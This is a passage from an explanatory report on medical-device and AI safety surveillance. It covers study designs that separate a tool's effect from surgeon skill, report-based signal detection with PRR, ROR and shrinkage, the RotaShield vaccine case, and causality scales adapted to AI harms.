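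The comparison between specialties has the same problem on a larger scale. There were 52.2 deaths per 100,000 procedures in heart, chest, head and neck surgery and 5.7 in gynecology, urology and general surgery. The researchers suggest that operations in the first group are more complex, and that surgeons in those fields used the robot less often and had less expertise with it. These explanations correspond to the arrows from difficulty and from skill in the causal diagram, and the reports do not show how much each contributed. The researchers acknowledge that they could not assess the effect of the surgical team's expertise.

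Later reports have the same gap. In *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that misplaced screws made up 163 of 265 events reported between August 2017 and November 2021. A screw can be misplaced because the robot aimed badly, the surgeon set up the scan badly, or the drill slipped on sloping bone.

### Designs that take the surgeon into account

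Researchers can separate a tool's effect from its users' skill in several ways. All of them require records on patients who came to no harm, so device reports alone are not enough.

| Design | What has to be true | Data needed for every patient, harmed or not |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing surgeons of similar skill | Within a group, nothing unmeasured affects both AI use and harm | Skill before the AI arrived, case difficulty, hospital, whether the AI was on |
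| Comparing surgeons with themselves | Nothing else changed when the AI arrived | Surgeon's identity, date of first AI use, case difficulty |
| Multilevel model | The model describes differences between surgeons correctly | Surgeon and hospital identities, each surgeon's running case count |
| Staggered rollout | Early and late adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend | Installation date at each hospital, results before and after, patients' home areas |
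| Randomization | People follow the assignment, and the AI does not affect the control cases | Assignment, actual AI use, full follow-up |

Public device reports don't include the surgeon's identity, the number of cases the surgeon had done before, or how often the AI was on when nothing went wrong. A better form could include the surgeon's experience, but even a perfect set of reports would cover only the 43 and 28 harmed patients in the invented example, not the 1,929 who weren't harmed.

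Grouping surgeons by skill (stratification) is the simplest design, and it depends on measuring skill at the right time. Ashtari Tafti used operations from 2004 to 2007, before the robot spread in England, so that the robot could not have influenced the scores. The score is a ratio:

skill score = predicted adverse events ÷ expected adverse events

A surgeon's skill score is the number of adverse events a statistical model predicts for the surgeon's own patients, divided by the number it predicts for the same patients under an average surgeon. If the model predicts 13 events for this surgeon and ten for an average one, the score is 1.3. A higher score means less skill. Grouping surgeons by score works only if each group includes operations with and without the AI. If no skilled surgeon ever uses the AI, that group has no AI-assisted operations to compare with the rest, and collecting more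 data won't fix this.

Comparing surgeons with themselves avoids having to measure skill, because whatever is constant about a surgeon cancels out. The Norwegian data show why this matters. Among the inexperienced doctors, the overall polyp rate rose from 31.9 percent before the AI to 36.3 percent after its removal, which looks like lasting improvement. But three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. If every doctor had kept exactly the same rate as before and only the number of colonoscopies had changed, the overall rate would still have risen to 35.8 percent. Almost the entire improvement came from who was doing the work. (The same calculation for the period with the AI gives 32.5 percent, well short of the 39.5 percent the doctors achieved, so that benefit survives.)

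Factors that change over time do not cancel out. The inexperienced doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they could have improved or got worse in that time without any AI. Their patients also changed. Those with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom the doctors found fewer polyps, fell from 26 to 15 percent of the total.

A multilevel model combines both kinds of comparison. In its basic form,

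log-odds of harm = surgeon's own level + effect of AI + effect of case difficulty

where the surgeons' levels follow a bell curve whose width the model estimates. Surgeons with few cases get pulled toward the average, which stops one unlucky week from branding a beginner as dangerous. The catch is that the standard version treats a surgeon's level as unrelated to how much that surgeon uses AI. That is false in the invented example and was false in England. Analysts can deal with this by adding each surgeon's average AI use to the model, or by using only the comparisons within surgeons.

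The surgeon's effect is also hard to separate from the hospital's. When Ashtari Tafti accounted for the hospital, the estimated variation between surgeons fell by 80 percent, so some of what looks like a surgeon's skill is due to the hospital.

Learning adds another layer. Davis, Ssemaganda and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating complex patient populations with hierarchical learning effects to support methods development*, built artificial patient records for testing methods that separate a device's own risk from the risk of people learning to use it. They used artificial data because nobody knows the true split in real records. Their simulation combines three independent risks:

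risk of harm = 1 − (1 − patient and device risk) × (1 − surgeon's learning risk) × (1 − hospital's learning risk)

With illustrative risks of 2, 4 and 1 percent, an early patient faces a 6.9 percent chance of harm. As the surgeon and hospital gain experience, the last two risks approach zero and the chance of harm falls toward 2 percent. An investigator who compared only the first few months of AI use with the old method would blame the device for almost five percentage points of risk that came from inexperience. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool should still count this added risk because its early patients will bear it, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the tool has less reason to do so.

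Staggered rollout makes it possible to compare hospitals that have the new technology with hospitals still waiting for it, as suggested for TruDi. In England, 23 hospitals adopted the surgical robot before 2011, another 23 adopted it between 2011 and 2014, and about 100 that offered the operation never did. The comparison can mislead if patients choose hospitals because of the technology. *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, a study of American hospitals, found that buying a robot brought a hospital more prostate cancer patients, partly from competitors, so it was no longer treating the same group of patients it would have had without the robot.

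Ashtari Tafti got around the problem by using the extra distance from a patient's home to a hospital with a robot, which affected which operation he got but should not otherwise have affected his recovery. As a check, the study looked at heart attack patients, who are not treated with surgical robots, and found that the same distance did not predict their deaths. The estimated benefit was about ten percentage points fewer adverse events. The raw gap was 11 points (19 percent against 8), so the method changed the average very little, but it also showed that less skilled surgeons gained the most. Adjustment also made little difference in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of 17,604 colonoscopies, where the odds ratio in favor of AI went from 1.11 to 1.12 after adjusting for the patients and doctors. But nobody can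 know in advance that adjustment will matter so little, and there is no way to check using device reports alone.

Randomization balances surgeons' skill between the groups without anyone having to measure it, provided each surgeon's patients are randomized individually. Randomizing 20 surgeons instead could easily put most of the good ones in one group. It is also hard to decide when to start the trial. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* advises waiting until operators have mastered a complex new device. But Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples (2016), in *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, warn that by then surgeons may already have decided which treatment is better, and those who are sure will be reluctant to randomize their patients.

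Budzyń and colleagues raise a problem specific to AI in their reply. If working with AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial's control group gets worse care than it would have before doctors started using AI, which makes the AI look better than it is. Detecting the drop from 4 to 3.25 percent in the invented example would also take about 9,700 patients in each arm, at the conventional 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level, and few makers of a software update will pay for a trial that large.

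### When the surgeon's mistake is part of the AI's effect

All of these designs adjust for the surgeon's characteristics before the AI was involved. Also adjusting for what the surgeon did with the AI's output, or excluding cases that a manufacturer attributed to user error, would often remove the effect under study.

Suppose surgeons skip a check of the anatomy in 10 percent of operations without AI and 20 percent with it, because a reassuring display makes the check feel unnecessary. Suppose also that harm follows in 10 percent of operations without the check and 2 percent of those with it, whether or not the AI is on. Overall harm is then 2.8 percent without AI and 3.6 percent with it. But an analyst who compares only operations with the check will find a harm rate of 2 percent both with and without AI, and one who compares only operations without the check will find 10 percent in both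 groups. The AI appears to have no effect in either comparison, although it causes eight extra harms per 1,000 operations.

Real data could be worse, because skill also affects who skips the check. Perhaps only careless surgeons skip it without AI, while some careful ones also skip it when they have AI. Comparing the two groups of skippers would then compare a mixed group with an all-careless one, which may even make the AI look protective.

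The same point underlies the objection to "user error" as a category. One doctor in 50 who follows a wrong suggestion may need training, but if accuracy drops by 11 points across 457 clinicians, blaming them individually makes little sense. A manufacturer that tested its product with realistic users could have anticipated the drop. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* attributes serious harm to operating practices that include incorrect cable connections and poor coordination between hand and foot controls. Those are mistakes by the team, but an engineer chose a plug that fits the wrong socket and decided where to put the controls.

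The objection has limits. A surgeon who ignores a clear warning, or uses a tool on patients it was never meant for, has made a mistake that few designs could prevent and that a skilled surgeon might have avoided. The surgeon's response to the AI also matters for prevention. If the harm comes from skipped checks, a better-trained model may do little good and could even make surgeons more complacent, but a screen that hides the AI's answer until the surgeon has looked might help. An analyst can first estimate the total effect without adjusting for the surgeon's response, then study the response separately to decide what to fix. The second step requires a record of what the surgeon saw and did next, whether or not the operation went well.

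## Finding signals in report counts: methods from vaccine and drug safety

Drug and vaccine regulators have worked for decades with reports that have many of the same gaps as device reports. They look for signals in two standard ways. Disproportionality analysis uses only the reports, while observed-to-expected analysis also needs the number of people exposed and the rate at which the event happens anyway. Neither method can establish a cause, but both can help investigators decide what to examine.

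### Comparing shares of reports

In disproportionality analysis, an analyst sorts reports into a two-by-two table. Here is an invented example for a surgical navigation device:

| | Wrong location | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device under study | a = 30 | b = 70 | 100 |
| Comparator devices | c = 200 | d = 1,800 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the problem's share of the device's reports divided by its share of the comparators' reports:

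PRR = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)] = 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc = 3.9

The two ratios are close when the problem makes up a small share of all reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, gives the usual measure of the ROR's uncertainty, which is the standard error of its natural logarithm, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d). This puts the 95 percent confidence interval in the example at 2.5 to 6.1. In the study, a drug and an event count as a signal if at least three reports mention both and the lower limit of the interval is above 1, criteria that the navigation device would also meet.

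These ratios are popular because analysts can calculate them without knowing how often people used the product. If surgeons performed twice as many operations, or a new owner passed on twice as many complaints of every kind, a and b would both double and the PRR would stay at 3. Comparing shares could therefore have ruled out two of the rival explanations for the rise in TruDi reports, but the eight reports from before the upgrade are too few to compare.

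The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) does not measure risk. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that these databases contain no data on people who used a product and came to no harm. A device that was ten times as likely as its rivals to cause each type of problem would still have a PRR of 1 for all of them.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. Segar and colleagues studied four heart catheter systems and found that 40.2 percent of the 403 reports on one of them, Varipulse, described a stroke or a similar event. For the other three systems together, the figure works out to 6.7 percent of 6,512 reports, so the PRR is about 6. But malfunctions made up 57 percent of the other systems' reports and only 27 percent of Varipulse's. Among reports of deaths and injuries alone, the ratio falls to about 3.5. That still warrants an investigation,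 but much of the original gap came from malfunction reports. Segar and colleagues did not test the differences between systems statistically, because the systems had been on sale for different lengths of time and their manufacturers reported differently.

Publicity can distort the ratio if it prompts reports of one problem more than others. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls this notoriety bias and gives the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug linked to muscle damage. After its withdrawal, reports of the same damage could rise for other drugs in its class. The guide suggests comparing reports from before and after the publicity, but notes that recent studies have found the bias less important than people once thought. News coverage of surgeons misled by AI could similarly affect reports of wrong locations.

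### Very small counts

Ratios based on one or two reports are unreliable. The expected number of reports for a device and a problem is

expected = device's reports × reports of the problem ÷ all reports

Suppose an AI tool has so few reports that the expected number reporting mislabeled images is 0.02, and one such report arrives. The observed number is 50 times the expected number. The ratio would be the same if 100 reports arrived when two were expected, but that would be far stronger evidence.

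Analysts deal with this by pulling small counts toward a ratio of 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* uses a simple version:

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

The single report now gives a ratio of 2.9, while the 100 reports give 40. For the navigation device, with 30 reports against about 11 expected, the ratio is still 2.7 to one decimal place. Many studies give the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, called the information component, which is 0 when reports match expectations and 1 when there are twice as many as expected.

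The method is Bayesian because adding 0.5 to both numbers amounts to starting with a belief that the true ratio is probably near 1 and revising it as reports arrive. (Formally, the count follows a Poisson distribution and the prior belief about the ratio is a gamma distribution with a mean of 1.) This starting belief matters most when an analyst tests many pairs of devices and problems. Testing 200 pairs with the confidence-interval rule should produce about five false signals even if nothing is wrong.

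Shrinkage also delays the detection of real problems in rarely reported devices. The complaint that Sonio Detect mislabeled fetal structures would hardly register in a statistical screen, so someone still has to read serious reports one by one.

*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (Rijhwani, 2026) applied a related model to 8,617 MAUDE reports on catheters that remove blood clots. It used years of reporting in place of procedure counts, so the results rank complications by how often people report them. Separate estimates for each manufacturer predicted unseen reports slightly better than one pooled estimate. Rijhwani takes this as evidence that complications differ between manufacturers' devices, but differences in how the manufacturers report could produce the same result.

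### How one product can hide another's signal

Now add 1,000 reports to the comparators in the navigation example, all from one product and all naming a wrong location. The comparators' share rises from 200 in 2,000 to 1,200 in 3,000, or 40 percent:

PRR = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The navigation device is exactly as faulty as before, yet it now looks better than average. Analysts call this masking.

Masking can be severe in real data. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of bone death for 34 drugs used as negative controls, meaning drugs that should show no link. Their RORs should have been near 1, but the median was 0.16. A few other drugs, some of them the subject of lawsuits, had generated so many reports of bone death that every other drug looked protective. At that median, a drug would have needed about six times the usual odds just to reach 1.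 Removing the drugs that slow bone loss and the HIV drugs named in lawsuits eliminated 58 percent of the cases but raised the median only to 0.38.

Masking on this scale seems to be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. In that study, the drug methylphenidate made up 51.3 percent of the comparison group. When the researchers used all reports on children as the comparison group instead, methylphenidate still had no strong signal, so its large share of the original group had not hidden one.

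AI reports lack the protection of a large database because a few products account for most of them. Babic and colleagues' sample of 943 reports includes 319 for the bioMérieux system. Suppose that 300 of those 319 carry a code for wrong output, compared with 10 percent of the reports for other products. A small AI tool with that code on six of its 20 reports would have a PRR of about 0.8 against the rest of the sample. Without the bioMérieux reports, its PRR would be 3.

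Removing the dominant product is the simplest remedy. *A stratification method based on clustering* describes another, which splits the database into groups with similar reporting frequencies and searches each group separately. Analysts can also compare a product with a narrower group, such as drugs for the same condition, but *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* notes that earlier analyses of this kind missed more real signals. With AI devices, a narrower comparison group is also more likely to have one dominant product.

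Comparison groups can also be too broad. If an analyst compared an AI tool with every device in MAUDE, software errors would almost inevitably look disproportionate, because dental implants generate huge numbers of reports and contain no software. It makes sense to run the analysis with several comparison groups, with and without the dominant product, and to publish all the results.

### How many coincidences to expect

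If regulators know how many people received a product, they can estimate how many would have fallen ill anyway. For a vaccine:

expected cases = doses × background rate × length of the window in years

Take one million doses, an illness that strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year, and a window of 42 days after each dose:

1,000,000 × (10 ÷ 100,000) × (42 ÷ 365) = 11.5

About 11 or 12 people will develop the illness within six weeks of their dose even if the vaccine is harmless. Chance will usually put the number between 5 and 18, so 30 reports would be a signal. Ten reports would be less reassuring than they look, because they would mean 20 cases if half of all cases go unreported.

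The background rate has to come from people similar to those who received the vaccine or drug. An illness that mostly affects infants will look alarming after an infant vaccine if the analyst uses the rate for the whole population.

### Fifteen reports about a rotavirus vaccine

RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, entered the US market in August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children. In trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated children and one of 4,633 in the control group developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the label mentioned the risk, and officials watched for it.

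By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares the observed cases with the number expected by chance. The manufacturer estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses, and before the vaccine was introduced, New York hospitals had seen 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. On those figures, 14 to 16 infants would develop intussusception within a week of a dose by chance. VAERS had 11 comparable reports.

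The count alone was therefore no cause for alarm, but underreporting and the timing of the illnesses were. The CDC knew that many cases go unreported, so the true number could be much higher than 11. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, all of them between the third and seventh day, according to the CDC's list of cases. Parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when an illness follows quickly, which could explain a cluster in the first week but not the absence of reported cases from the first two days.

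The CDC then turned to data that included healthy infants. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50 because there were few cases. Minnesota had a similar rate among recently vaccinated infants.

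On July 16 the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine and said the data suggested a causal link but did not establish one. Waiting carried little risk, because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. For a vaccine against a disease that was already spreading, the same evidence might have justified a different decision.

Two larger studies settled the question, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who did not. Three to seven days after their first dose, infants were 37 times as likely to develop it as unvaccinated infants (95 percent confidence interval 12.6 to 110.1). The other study followed 463,277 children in managed care organizations and found a 30-fold increase in risk (8.8 to 104.9). The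 vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

By the end of the year, the number of VAERS reports had risen from 15 to 112, all for illnesses that began before mid-August. Most of these cases must have already occurred or been about to occur when the CDC did its calculation, but people reported them only after the announcement. Plotting the reports by the date they were received would have made the problem appear to grow just as doctors stopped giving the vaccine.

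### The Vaccine Safety Datalink

The second of those studies used medical records from large health plans. The CDC has a standing project for this kind of research, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, and credits its team among the contributors to the July 1999 report. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, the project began in 1990 and has 13 member sites, 11 of which supply electronic health records in a common format. Researchers can see who received a vaccine, when, and what happened afterward.

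The Datalink is just as useful when a signal turns out to be weak. By September 2007, VAERS had received 160 reports of intussusception after a later rotavirus vaccine, RV5. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, comparison with background rates showed no increase over 21 days, but the reports clustered in the first week, as they had with RotaShield. Researchers then checked the Datalink, which received new records every week, and found no increase in risk through 30 days among children vaccinated between May 2006 and May 2008. Anyone who had treated the cluster as proof would have concluded from timing alone that RV5 carried a risk like RotaShield's. The Datalink could still have missed a much smaller risk.

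### A memo about ten deaths

In late November 2025, Vinay Prasad, then the head of the FDA's vaccine center, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten of the 96 children whose deaths were reported to VAERS from 2021 to 2024. The memo contained no clinical evidence, according to CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece. CBS News' *FDA official, without providing data, claims link* reports that Prasad connected the deaths to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, but did not share details such as the children's ages. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *FDA Makes Unjustified Claims about COVID Vaccine Deaths*, other FDA staff had already examined the reports, and Prasad did not explain in the memo why he had reached a different conclusion. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

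Some deaths after vaccination will be coincidences. Suppose that about 20 million children received a vaccine and that about 15 in 100,000 children die each year from all causes. About 345 would die within 42 days of a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. Therefore, 96 death reports alone are no evidence that the vaccine killed anyone.

It is also not evidence that the vaccine killed no one. Myocarditis is a recognized rare side effect of mRNA vaccines, so a few deaths are plausible. Studies in the United States and other countries have repeatedly found that COVID-19 vaccines do not raise the risk of death, but studies of whole populations could miss ten deaths among millions of children. Settling the question would require each child's heart findings, test results and other possible causes of death. The memo presented a conclusion about cause without that evidence, so readers could not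 distinguish deaths caused by the vaccine from coincidental ones.

### Changes to VAERS in 2025 and 2026

Control over VAERS became a political issue in 2025. Peter Marks, Prasad's predecessor, left the FDA partly because he had tried to deny the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., unrestricted access to the database, according to Marks's account in Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

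AEMS, which began displaying VAERS reports in March 2026, omits most of their narrative and outcome details. The Association of Immunization Managers expects this to lead to more mistaken claims of vaccine injury. CDC Wonder, an older search tool, has more detail and now includes follow-up reports, but it is harder to use.

On October 8, 2026, HHS (2026) announced several actions on vaccine injuries, including a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS, a requirement for electronic health records to capture adverse events after vaccination, and a way to file reports by phone. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott welcomes easier reporting but objects that the payments would reward doctors for attributing an illness to a vaccine without anyone checking whether they are right. The number of recorded injuries would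 then rise even without an increase in actual injuries.

If doctors had reported every case in 1999, the number of RotaShield reports would have exceeded the expected number much sooner. But paying for reports would abruptly change the probability that a case is reported, so analysts couldn't compare counts from before and after the change. They would also need to confirm each diagnosis, as the CDC did with X-rays for all 15 RotaShield infants. Paying hospitals to report AI failures would involve the same trade-off.

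### Why AI devices are harder

RotaShield was close to an ideal case for these methods. A distinctive illness appeared within days, about once in every 10,000 doses, and *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* credits those features for the success. AI devices lack most of them:

| | Vaccines | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Doses distributed, with an estimate of the share given | Often in company or hospital logs, seldom public |
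| Product | One formula, in numbered lots | Model versions that change, sometimes without users noticing |
| Date of exposure | Day of the injection | Clear for a single scan, continuous for a monitor |
| Time window | Usually days or weeks | Minutes for a navigation error, years for a missed cancer |
| Background rate | Illness before the vaccine or among unvaccinated people | The same error without AI, which few hospitals measure |
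| Typical harm | A new illness | Often a late diagnosis of an illness the patient already had |

Vaccine researchers also struggle when these features are missing. The CDC considers conditions with a delayed or gradual onset much harder to evaluate, and the old oral polio vaccine caused paralysis only about once in a million doses.

The comparison that helped with RotaShield is not possible when exposure is continuous. A heart monitor under the skin runs day and night, so every abnormal rhythm occurs while the patient is using it, and there is no "week after the dose" in which to look for a cluster.

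For errors of omission, such as a missed brain bleed, the analyst needs to know how often radiologists miss bleeds without the tool. The background rate of brain bleeds is the wrong comparison because the tool didn't cause the bleeds. In the earlier invented example, radiologists missed 20 of 100 bleeds alone and 12 with the tool, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.6. That ratio fairly summarizes the tool's overall effect, but it doesn't show the three patients whose bleeds the radiologists would have caught without the tool. A vaccine that prevented one kind of bowel obstruction while causing another would pose the same problem, but researchers could at least tell the two illnesses apart.

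### Treating the model version as the exposure

Some of these obstacles shrink if analysts treat the model version, rather than the device, as the exposure. An update has an installation date, and the previous version is a natural comparator. Suppose a chest X-ray tool has 40 reports for its latest version, 18 of them about missed findings, and 160 reports for earlier versions, 24 about missed findings. The PRR is 45 percent divided by 15 percent, or 3. Because all of the reports concern one product, differences between manufacturers don't affect the PRR, and no other company's product can mask the signal.

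The same table can be used to compare reports with the AI on and off. For TruDi, an analyst could compare the share of reports that name a wrong location between operations with the automatic labels on and operations without them. Drug researchers similarly compare a new drug with established treatments for the same disease, as in *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS*. This kind of comparison reduces the differences between patients but doesn't remove them.

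Observed-to-expected analysis can be adapted as well. Suppose hospitals run 50,000 head scans in the year after an update, 2 percent of the patients have a bleed, and radiologists using the previous version missed 8 percent of bleeds:

expected misses = 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.08 = 80

If the new version doubles the miss rate, there will be 160 misses instead of 80. If only 2 percent of misses lead to a report, the FDA should expect 3.2 reports instead of 1.6. But even if the update were harmless, there would be about a 22 percent chance of three or more reports. If the hospitals searched their own records and found half of all the misses, they would see about 80 instead of 40, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

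Neither method can use a version that nobody recorded. Restricting the analysis to reports that name a version could create a false signal, because people are more likely to write the version down when they already suspect the update.

Frequent updates make signals harder to detect even with perfect records. If a vendor replaced its model every month, a few reports a year would be spread over 12 versions, and shrinkage would pull nearly every ratio back toward 1. Combining versions would raise the counts but could hide one bad update among 11 good ones. To combine versions sensibly, an analyst would need the vendor's list of what changed in each release.

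These comparisons would miss some faults. If every version of a tool misses faint bleeds in elderly patients, the share of missed bleeds will be the same for each and the PRR will be 1. Comparing the tool with competing products won't help if their developers trained them on similar scans. To find the fault, someone would have to recheck elderly patients' scans for bleeds that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

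## How to judge whether AI caused harm in a single case

Report counts can show which product or version to investigate, but not which of the reported patients it harmed. The World Health Organization's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), a manual for committees that review vaccine reports, distinguishes whether a vaccine can cause an event in a population ("Can it?") from whether it did in a particular patient ("Did it?"). Answering the first question takes studies like those on RotaShield, and a single report rarely gives a definite answer to the second. Drug and vaccine assessors have standard methods for the second question, and investigators can adapt much of these methods to AI.

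### How assessors judge a drug or a vaccine

Most of the methods use the same criteria. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* compared ten of them at a Brazilian hospital. The ten methods combined five criteria: whether the timing fits, whether earlier publications describe the reaction, whether something else could explain it, whether it improved when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again.

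The Naranjo scale turns such criteria into a score. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) lists ten questions, each scored from −1 to +2. The drug counts as a "definite" cause at 9 points or more, "probable" at 5 to 8, "possible" at 1 to 4, and "doubtful" at 0 or less. Timing, re-exposure and the absence of other causes can add the most, at two points each.

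In the WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, assessors use their judgment instead of points to choose among six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, and two for cases with too little information. A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but something else could explain the event. "Certain" generally requires the reaction to return when the patient is given the drug again, which doctors rarely risk. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such a return in only 0.4 percent of the FDA's drug reports from 2024.

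A vaccine can't be withdrawn once injected, so the WHO method for vaccines relies less on seeing what happens when exposure stops. Assessors confirm the diagnosis and check that the vaccine was given before the event. They then work through a checklist covering other causes, known links to the vaccine, timing, and evidence against a link. Finally, they classify the case as consistent with a causal link, inconsistent with one (coincidental), or indeterminate, unless missing information makes it unclassifiable.

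Physical evidence sometimes settles what caused the harm. WHO gives the example of a British teenager whose death people blamed on the HPV vaccine until a post-mortem found a tumor in her chest. Physical evidence can also implicate a vaccine. Investigators suspected that a mumps vaccine had caused 311 cases of meningitis, and in 96 of them laboratories found the vaccine virus in the patient's spinal fluid.

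The vaccine method also handles human error sensibly. If a nurse stores or injects a vaccine wrongly and the patient is hurt, the method still classifies the case as consistent with a causal link to immunization, but under a separate subheading. Investigators of possible AI harm could treat user error the same way.

### How often assessors agree

Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

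kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. When six raters judged 63 published cases without the Naranjo scale, kappa for each pair of raters was no higher than about 0.4. With the scale, it was between 0.69 and 0.86.

Later users of the Naranjo scale did worse. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues found many of its questions hard to answer for children admitted to hospital, and designed a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, to replace it (*Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, 2011). Mouton, Mehta and colleagues then tested the Liverpool tool against the WHO-UMC system in South Africa (*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, 2017).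 LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, cites a further test of the Naranjo scale.

| Method | Raters and cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naranjo | Naranjo and colleagues: six raters, 63 cases | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Naranjo | Gallagher and colleagues: seven raters, two sets of 40 cases | 0.45 and 0.44 |
| Naranjo | Study cited by LiverTox: two raters, 225 cases of suspected liver injury | 0.17 |
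| Liverpool | Gallagher and colleagues: seven raters, the second set of 40 | 0.60 |
| Liverpool | Mouton and colleagues: four raters, 48 cases | 0.27 |
| WHO-UMC | Mouton and colleagues: the same raters and cases | 0.61 |
| WHO-UMC | Ha and colleagues: three experts, 337 drug assessments | 0.76 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the cases differ in difficulty. Still, agreement was higher among a tool's developers than among outsiders for both the Naranjo scale and the Liverpool tool. Practice also seems to matter, since the three experts in the last row missed their agreement target in a first trial and reached it only after discussing how to interpret the categories.

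Raters in the original Naranjo study disagreed most about alternative causes. This suggests that AI cases will be hard to agree on, because the disease, the hardware and the user are nearly always possible alternatives. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their raters could agree and all be wrong, because no independent standard shows which reactions a drug really caused.

### The same questions for AI

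Each question on the Naranjo scale has a rough counterpart for AI:

| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Has this version made the same error before? |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the output appear before the decision it supposedly changed? |
| Did the patient improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Does the error disappear with the AI off? |
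| Did the reaction return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | Does the same input produce the same error again? |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Could the disease, hardware or user explain the harm without the AI? |
| Did a placebo bring it back? | −1 | +1 | Do users make the same mistake when the AI gives no useful output? |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | Does a log show the wrong output on the screen? |
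| Did a higher dose make it worse? | +1 | 0 | Does the error grow as the suspect feature of the input gets stronger? |
| Had the patient reacted this way before? | +1 | 0 | Did the AI make this error on the patient's earlier scans? |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Does a second scan or test confirm the harm? |

The counterparts work better as a checklist than as a score. The points were chosen for drugs, and Gallagher and colleagues found no published justification for them even for that use.

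Stopping and re-exposure are easier to test when the suspected cause is AI. An investigator can replay a case by running its recorded inputs through the same model version, or through the product with the AI off, to see what would have differed. This puts nobody at risk, works even if the patient has died, and can be repeated hundreds of times. But it re-exposes only the software, because the person who read the output now knows how the case ended and can't judge it afresh.

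### Replaying a case step by step

Investigators first need the exact input the model received. For a tool that reads scans, this is the image, which may differ from the archived copy if other software compressed it on the way to the model. For a language model, the input includes the user's prompt, any records the software added, and instructions from the vendor that the user never saw. Without the exact input, investigators can only rerun the model on a guess at what it received. A hospital may have to get the input from the vendor, who usually also writes the conclusion in the device report.

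They then need the same model version with the same settings, including any alert threshold the hospital chose. Updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9 percent had received a version update. If the vendor has retired the old version, running the case on the new one tests a different product. A correct answer might only mean that the vendor has since fixed the fault.

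The next step is to reproduce the output, but some models give different answers to the same input. Ha and colleagues asked language models to classify each drug five times at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimize randomness, and agreement between runs (kappa) still ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. One correct rerun therefore doesn't show that the original output was correct. An error that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 reruns, and it takes 59 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the original output was logged, the log is better evidence of what the user saw than any number of reruns.

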